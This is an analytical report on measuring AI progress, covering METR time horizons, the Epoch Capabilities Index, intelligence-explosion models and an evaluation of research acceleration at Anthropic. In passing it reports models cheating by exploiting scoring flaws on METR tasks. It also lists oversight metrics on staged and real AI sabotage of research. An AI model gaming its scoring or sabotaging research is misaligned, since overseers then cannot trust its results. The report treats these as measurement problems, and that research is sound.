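Cutting a task-length estimate by 20 percent removes about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the fastest rate METR has reported. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty intervals around the estimates.

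METR's January release also contained several doubling times, all of which predate the correction:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 figure for the new suite borrows old estimates for the models before GPT-4, which METR did not test again.)

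Any doubling time depends on the chosen starting date and set of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the post-2023 doubling time fell by more than a month without any new AI. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 or 57 percent, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A minister's trigger set at a doubling time of 150 days would have fired because METR had improved its test.

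Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI in the range between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore include some of this easier growth.

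It can't be the whole explanation, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. They rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over that year could have been anywhere from two months to more than five.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons changed more. For example, counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28 to 47 percent. An error that makes every task look too long or too short shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave its hardest tasks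 to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent progress would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check for this bias without more data from METR.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs many tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The longest took about 30 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit, and the interval around its estimate stretched to 66 hours.

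Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to around 8 or 20. Becker gave the 14.5-hour figure from memory, and it is higher than the 12 hours Lee reports, perhaps because it predates the correction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

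Cheating can affect an estimate even more than missing tasks. METR's June 2026 estimate of the task length OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11 to 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. An attempt that exploits a flaw in the scoring can count as a failure, because the agent didn't do the work, or as a success, because it produced the required result. The two ends of the range are 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months.

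Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive and hard to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to attempt one.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of results on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research. The rest of the title is "and are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.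 Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. (Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the original figure was about seven months.)

The new tasks make it possible to measure agents on longer work, but measurements near the new upper limit may still be imprecise. The longest tasks are the hardest to time, and an estimated human time is weaker evidence than a measured one.

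Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." The rating of newer models is hard to reconcile with the staff's view that no design was useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

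METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September. In its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, instead of relying on a time horizon, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Automating research requires a model that can pick a promising question and recognise a bad argument, as well as write the code. Such tasks may be better evidence of whether AI progress is fast, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish, and nobody yet has a series of results long enough to show a change of pace.

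### How long a change of pace takes to detect

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and the doubling time then shortens to four. If each doubling counts as one unit, the old slope is 1/7, or 0.143 doublings a month, and the new one is 1/4, or 0.25. Analysts have to detect a difference of 0.107 doublings a month. Suppose also that METR measures one frontier model every two months, and that each result misses the trend by a typical amount σ, again in doublings. When analysts fit a straight line to the results, the uncertainty in its slope is:

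standard error = σ / √(sum of squared deviations in time)

A deviation in time is the gap between a measurement's date and the average date. Seven measurements taken every two months from month 0 to month 12 have an average date of month 6. Their deviations are −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the squares add up to 112. With σ at 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / √112, or 0.047. Two standard errors are 0.094, which is less than the 0.107 difference between the old and new slopes, so 12 months of measurements are enough to put the slopes more than two standard errors apart. Six measurements over ten months would leave them within two standard errors of each other.

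METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 imply a σ of about 0.5 doublings. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider, running from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. A 95 percent interval spans about 3.9σ, so σ is about 0.95 doublings. With errors that large, analysts need ten measurements over 18 months.

| Change in doubling time | σ (doublings) | Time to reach two standard errors | Growth in the horizon meanwhile |
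|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months to 4 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8-fold |
| 7 months to 4 | 0.95 | 18 months | 23-fold |
| 4 months to 2 | 0.5 | 6 months | 8-fold |
| 4 months to 2 | 0.95 | 10 months | 32-fold |

Analysts would notice a sharper acceleration sooner, but the horizon would have grown at least as much by then. Starting from 16 hours, 8-fold growth would bring it to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, and 23-fold growth would bring it to about nine working weeks. The longest task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite took 30 hours. If an acceleration began at Mythos Preview's level, the horizon would exceed that length within the first four months, long before anyone could confirm the acceleration.

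The calculation assumes that analysts know the exact old slope and the month it changed, that each model's error is independent and of the same size, and that METR keeps to the schedule. In practice, analysts would have to find the date of the change, which takes longer. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, because analysts would miss a true difference of exactly that size about half the time. To detect the change five times out of six, they would need 16 months with the smaller error and 24 with the larger.

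If analysts trust the old trend's estimate of the horizon in the month when the pace changed, they only have to measure how far later models rise above that trend, and the wait falls from 12 and 18 months to 8 and 12. METR also gives every model largely the same tasks, so some errors push all the horizons in the same direction and cancel out of the slope, which also shortens the wait.

METR publishes less regularly than the calculation assumes. It added a new record-holder to the chart about every seven weeks between December 2025 and May 2026, but skipped some prominent models. METR says that each evaluation takes at least a week or two, that its capacity is limited, and that it publishes only when it has an estimate it is confident in. Such estimates are hardest to produce for the most interesting models, those at the top of the suite.

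More frequent testing would help only a little. If METR measured a model every month instead of every two, detection would take 10 months instead of 12 with a σ of 0.5, and 15 instead of 18 with a σ of 0.95. Reducing σ from 0.95 to 0.5 while still testing every two months would save six months. A government that wants earlier warning should therefore pay for more long tasks with measured human times. At METR's minimum wage, three attempts at each of thirty 160-hour tasks would cost $720,000, which is negligible compared with the cost of a data centre, so finding the programmers would be harder than funding the work.

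In the fast-world example, which allows two years, ministers need six months to decide on new security rules and three more to introduce them. The rules arrive in time if detection takes 12 months, for a total of 21, but not if it takes 18, for a total of 27. Neither case leaves enough time for a new power supply.

### The capabilities index and the cyber tasks

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a broader measure of progress that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because it can't rank weak models that all score near zero or strong ones that all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that solves this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at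 the same time, using models that have taken several tests to link the easy ones to the hard ones. The method doesn't need data on how long tasks take humans.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167. The best score has risen by roughly 14 or 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The pace has been fairly steady since then, with a rate of about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

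The ECI and the time horizon broadly agree. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the conversion comes from the same models and both measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics. But the index can help to check a surprising horizon. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview, whose horizon caused the alarm, was not far off the ECI trend. When a model rises well above the trend on METR's chart but not on the index, the cause is probably noise in the horizon or a gain confined to software.

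Analysts also use the index to fill gaps in METR's series. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models in late 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the old relation between the index and the horizon still holds beyond the range METR could check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks performance on its own cybersecurity tasks. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported results above the trend since 2024. It also put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months. In the first half of 2026, the ECI was on its trend and the cyber tasks were above theirs, while METR's horizons were too uncertain to settle the difference. Cyber skill may have grown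 faster than general ability. A government has reason to act on the cyber result even in a slow world, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous whether or not it can do research. The result is weaker as evidence of a fast world, because one narrow skill can improve quickly without the others.

### Checkable tasks in a slow world

All these trends are based largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can improve models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an automatic way to recognise success, which is available for code and mathematics but not for most other work. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. If companies have found an efficient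 way to train models for one kind of task, METR's chart would rise steeply even if AI progress were slow overall.

METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that when METR scored its longer tasks for messiness in 2025, they averaged 3.2 out of 16. None scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses METR's own list of differences to add that the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will transform the economy.

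The length of tasks AI agents can complete, called their horizon, depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Naam calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while horizons projected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

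Growth matters more than level for separating fast worlds from slow ones. A constant 40-fold gap would only delay a given capability, by about five doublings, or 21 months at a four-month doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a steep METR curve is compatible with a long slow world, but five months of data from one company cannot establish that the gap is widening.

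A fast world might also need less judgment from AI than the objection assumes. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and checking whether a score improved. Faster progress on these tasks alone could speed up research overall, with people still choosing the questions. The time horizon can't show whether this has happened. That requires evidence from inside a developer, which METR set out to gather in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

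The objection lowers the likelihood ratio of further growth, but the horizon is still useful to a government. Suppose the probability that the horizon keeps doubling every four months for another year is 0.95 in a fast world and 0.6 in a slow one. The ratio is then about 1.6, and a government that gave the fast world a 30 percent chance would raise that to 40. If the growth clearly stopped, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.4, or one eighth, and the same government would drop from 30 percent to 5. These probabilities are invented, but the imbalance should hold for other reasonable choices, because longer horizons are almost certain in a fast world and could easily occur in a slow one too. The chart is therefore better evidence that a frontier-first government has overcommitted than that an adoption-first government should switch. To justify switching, an adoption-first government would need to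 see the doubling time shorten again and performance on judgment-heavy tasks improve along with it.

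## How automated AI research could speed up progress, and what would reveal it

The case for a frontier-first strategy relies on a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Time horizons can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Developers improve AI by using more computing power or by writing better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and scaffolds. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the software research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They make this assumption to study the part of the feedback loop of AI improving AI that could run fastest, since better software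 needs no new factories, but they don't expect the stock of chips to stay fixed in practice.

### The condition for acceleration

More efficient software speeds up progress by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, but progress can still slow because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson use a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer even though more researchers are working on it.

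Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. That can't happen, so a physical limit or something else outside the example would have to stop it first.

Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They also count a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubled efficiency would. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1.

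The same condition appears in a standard equation from the economics of growth. If *A* is software efficiency and AI does all the research, then:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how strongly extra research effort raises the rate of progress, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better, and *r* is λ/β. Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Setting β to 1 gives these results:

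| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% more | 6.5 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 13% less | 9 days |

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. At an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last if β is set to 1. Eth and Davidson's version is equivalent to setting λ to 1 instead, which makes each doubling take 35 percent longer.

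Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and they roughly guess that fully automated research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed, even with an *r* of 0.7. They compare this, very roughly, with a year of today's progress from software, chips and spending combined. AI could already do all the research itself by then, so a government might face the most dangerous year of the transition even though the feedback loop was dying out.

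### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from research by people. Eth and Davidson focus mostly on image recognition, where Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for optimising plans under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

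Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains these figures leave out. Better prompting and scaffolds multiply the benefit of better training and might double *r*, and new abilities might double it again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the past gains came while researchers had more chips every year. A companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50 percent.

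These adjustments are mostly judgment, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold. The image-recognition data also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to run one. And *r* must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what software can get out of a given set of chips. Davidson and colleagues guess that the limit is about 13 orders of magnitude away. If it is much closer, an explosion could stop before it changed much.

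### Scarce computing power

AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, which need chips. If a developer gained a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that automating AI research could greatly speed up progress.

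The dispute is about how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as arguing that compute and research labour are complements in frontier experiments. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon produce almost no further progress, however high *r* was.

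Even a milder bottleneck could prevent software progress from accelerating on its own. Suppose extra labour always helps, but compute accounts for two thirds of the contribution to research and labour for one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then has a third of the effect of doubling both inputs. If *r* is estimated from years when both were growing, it has to exceed 3 for software alone to accelerate, and most of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is below that. Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made this calculation, with two thirds as their guess at compute's share of research spending, and all their central estimates of *r* fell below 1.

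Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failing runs early. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need little compute.

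The strength of these replies depends on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies this as a crux. Chan and colleagues cite one discouraging comparison, in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Researchers limited to the smaller scale would have badly underestimated it. Past researchers could also find new easy improvements each time they got bigger machines, but automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not.

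Training would also slow a loop whose doublings took days, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that a new leading model takes about three months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could allow a run that took a third of the time and was still effectively ten times larger. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

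If better software can't sustain the feedback loop alone, adding better chips might. Davidson and colleagues give a 75 percent chance that progress would accelerate once AI had automated chip design as well as software, and 90 percent once robots were also building the chip factories. These versions would take longer to get going, since a new chip takes months to reach data centres in quantity and a new factory takes years to build. A software explosion would probably start in the United States, but an explosion that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed new factories could favour China and the Gulf states. For these countries, evidence of a compute bottleneck suggests they would have more time and more bargaining power.

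### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think both sides have learned about as much as they can from the historical data. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that became part of the transformer. Counting one company's staff and chips misses what the company learns from universities. The standard equation comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. It also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

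Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. A funder could give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much they discover. Other experiments could test whether methods developed on small models keep their advantage on large ones, or separate the gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely. They admit that the most realistic tests would need enough compute to train a frontier model, which few organisations have. An ordinary science budget could cover the smaller experiments, and a government could commission them now without waiting for a company to publish anything.

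### Observations for and against a fast takeoff

The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists what its author would count as evidence and how strong it would be. It includes only evidence in favour, so most of the opposite results in the last column of this table are inferences from the list.

| Observation in favour | Strength | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|
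| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limit | Strong | Progress slows when chip supply does |
| Good trials find that research labour has compounding returns | Strong | Trials find returns below the threshold |
| Universities and chip-starved Chinese developers keep making major algorithmic advances | Strong | Major advances come only from those with the most chips |
| Methods from small experiments work on large models | Strong | Gains shrink or disappear at scale |
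| Developers with fewer chips keep up through talent | Medium | Rankings follow chip stocks |
| AI coding tools make researchers much more productive | Weaker | Researchers gain little |
| Breakthroughs as big as the transformer keep arriving at the same intervals | Weak | The gaps between them lengthen |

The author treats faster coding as a weaker sign because once AI writes all the code, progress will probably depend on "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Evidence on whether ideas will run out is also weak, because today's pace of progress is a poor guide to how difficult untried ideas will be.

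The first observation in the table would be very informative, but a government can't count on seeing it, because chip supply has to stall first. If developers get more chips and more AI labour in the same year, faster progress could be due to either. A government can observe advances by universities every year, but outsiders may not know whether a large developer had already made the same discovery in secret.

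A commenter on the post doubts that any of this evidence is very informative, arguing that an explosion would depend on some mental ability that AI can expand but people can't, such as quickly inventing theories that would take humans a thousand years. Using returns to human research to predict an explosion would then be like using data from years before a virus existed to predict its spread. The author replies that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, so low returns now should at least make an early explosion less likely. The author expects some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

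### Fourteen metrics for research automation

Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute GovAI, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could collect. The metrics measure how much of the research AI has taken over, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues also assigned the ratings in this table.

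| Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial or political sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research | High | Low |
| Controlled comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
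| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Role of AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
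| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

To track researchers' time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. It would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity. If researchers moved from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its work, Chan and colleagues would regard that as strong evidence of automation. But the software can't observe someone thinking on a walk, and time use also changes when managers change priorities.

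The compute metric tracks how a company splits its chip use among training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which includes running its own coding and research agents. A rise in internal inference relative to customer use suggests automation, because ordinary business growth would tend to raise both. But the ratio could fall even as research became more automated, if a company short of revenue diverted chips to customers. Companies guard these figures, and many stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

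The capital share is simple accounting:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on staff and everything else, compute makes up 60 percent of its spending. Buying another $6 billion of compute for a bigger training run would raise that share to 75 percent, even though AI had not taken over anyone's work. A government should therefore read the share alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. If the extra compute goes to research agents instead of training, automation is the more likely explanation for the rise.

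Controlled comparisons assign the same research tasks to people, to AI alone, and to people working with AI under fixed rules. If mixed teams beat AI alone, people still add something. Once AI alone does as well as the teams, a company has much less reason to keep people involved. Experts are expensive to recruit, but using beginners instead could make AI look ready too soon. The results also tilt towards AI when tasks are well defined and towards teams when they are ambiguous.

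The comparisons and the research tests are leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do the work before companies can hand it over, but they are hard to translate into a date. Time use, compute division and capital share mostly lag, since they record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time lagging metrics look worrying, there may be much less time left to act.

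Even accurate measurements of how much AI research is automated could miss the point at which progress speeds up sharply. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast if AI does a fraction *f* of it instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Automating 90 percent of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. A trigger based on the share of work that AI does would therefore have to become much more sensitive near 100 percent, where the measurements are least likely to be precise.

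### Two camps and the same evidence

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and officials to discuss which indicators would distinguish slow from fast automation. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levels off below human ability in some important areas. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that new data might not settle this disagreement, because each camp had assumptions that could explain away evidence for the other view.

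People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can often explain the same evidence. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software tools and predict that performance will soon catch up. If AI takes over more research tasks every month, those who expect fast progress think each task will speed up the automation of the next. Those who expect slow progress reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will stall when those run out. In terms of Bayes' rule, each side thinks the evidence is nearly as likely if progress will be slow as if it will be fast, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and nobody has to change their mind. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect an intelligence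 explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

The participants also disagreed about what will happen to human work. Some tasks may resist automation and slow the rest of the research. Or progress may keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research could speed up a lot while people remain central to it. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for this by recording which tasks researchers take on once AI does their old ones.

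They also rank research skills from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. Several tests existed for engineering and a few for experiments, but they knew of none for the two highest skills. Evidence about those skills may not appear until shortly before full automation. A partial solution is to measure how quickly AI progresses through the lower ones. The camps could dispute this too, since the steps may not be equally hard.

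### A result that would divide them

Both camps would find the effect of AI labour harder to explain away if compute were held fixed. A developer could give research teams equal compute budgets, randomly assign many more AI researchers to some teams, and measure how much each team improved the software. It would then test the best improvements on a large model. If automated research greatly speeds up progress, teams with more AI labour should keep finding more improvements, and these should work at scale. If it does not, the extra labour should soon stop helping, or the gains should shrink on the large model. Both camps would need to write down beforehand what size of effect they would accept.

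A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one. After a positive result, the slow camp could still argue that some human task will block full automation, but it could no longer cite scarce compute. After a negative result, the fast camp could make the commenter's argument that more capable AI would behave differently. Suppose a positive result has a probability of 0.6 in a fast world and 0.15 in a slow one. A government that initially put the probability of a fast world at 30 percent would raise it to 63 percent after a positive result and lower it to 17 percent after a negative one. These probabilities are invented, but a positive result that strong would justify switching strategy if the two possible mistakes were equally bad.

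The alternative is to wait for automation and watch whether software efficiency doubles faster each time. With β at 1 and a first doubling of one month, three doublings would take 3.7 months at an *r* of 0.7 and 2.6 months at 1.2. A government would have its answer quickly, but software would already be eight times more efficient, and even security rules that take only three months to introduce would take effect after several more doublings. A trial can be run years earlier, but only a frontier developer has the chips for the large-scale test. A government that wanted the answer in time would therefore have to pay a developer to cooperate or require cooperation by law.

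## What measurements inside AI companies show

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, but did not let it run a controlled trial. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This is the strongest public evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check very little of it.

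### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about 15 employees and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, and a shortened version is public.

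*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints METR's summary of the records. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.) The records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much employees thought AI helped them. Chan and colleagues had proposed that companies collect several of these metrics. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

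Most of the team shared the estimate of "around twice", based on everything they saw. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

The result is a little more persuasive because METR, according to thezvi, had not expected substantial acceleration. Its reasons were that research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and that much past progress came from larger training runs. A company would therefore need a remarkable increase in some other input to double its overall pace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

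### The index behind the estimate

The evidence most visible to outsiders is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a passage from the study in which METR equates the past year's progress on benchmarks with the progress made in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

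The uncertainty is wider than the interval. Brinsa explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for how the index spaces tasks by difficulty. Nobody can directly observe how much harder one test is than another, so analysts have to make assumptions. The further apart they assume the hardest tasks are, the more progress recent models appear to have made from the same results. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

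Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR separately warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic used to gain 12 points a year while its competitors gained 15, and it now gains 23, its current rate is 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only 1.5 times theirs, and part of the change is Anthropic catching up.

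The AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress for the same reason time horizons may. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in the real world.

### Compute, hiring and AI

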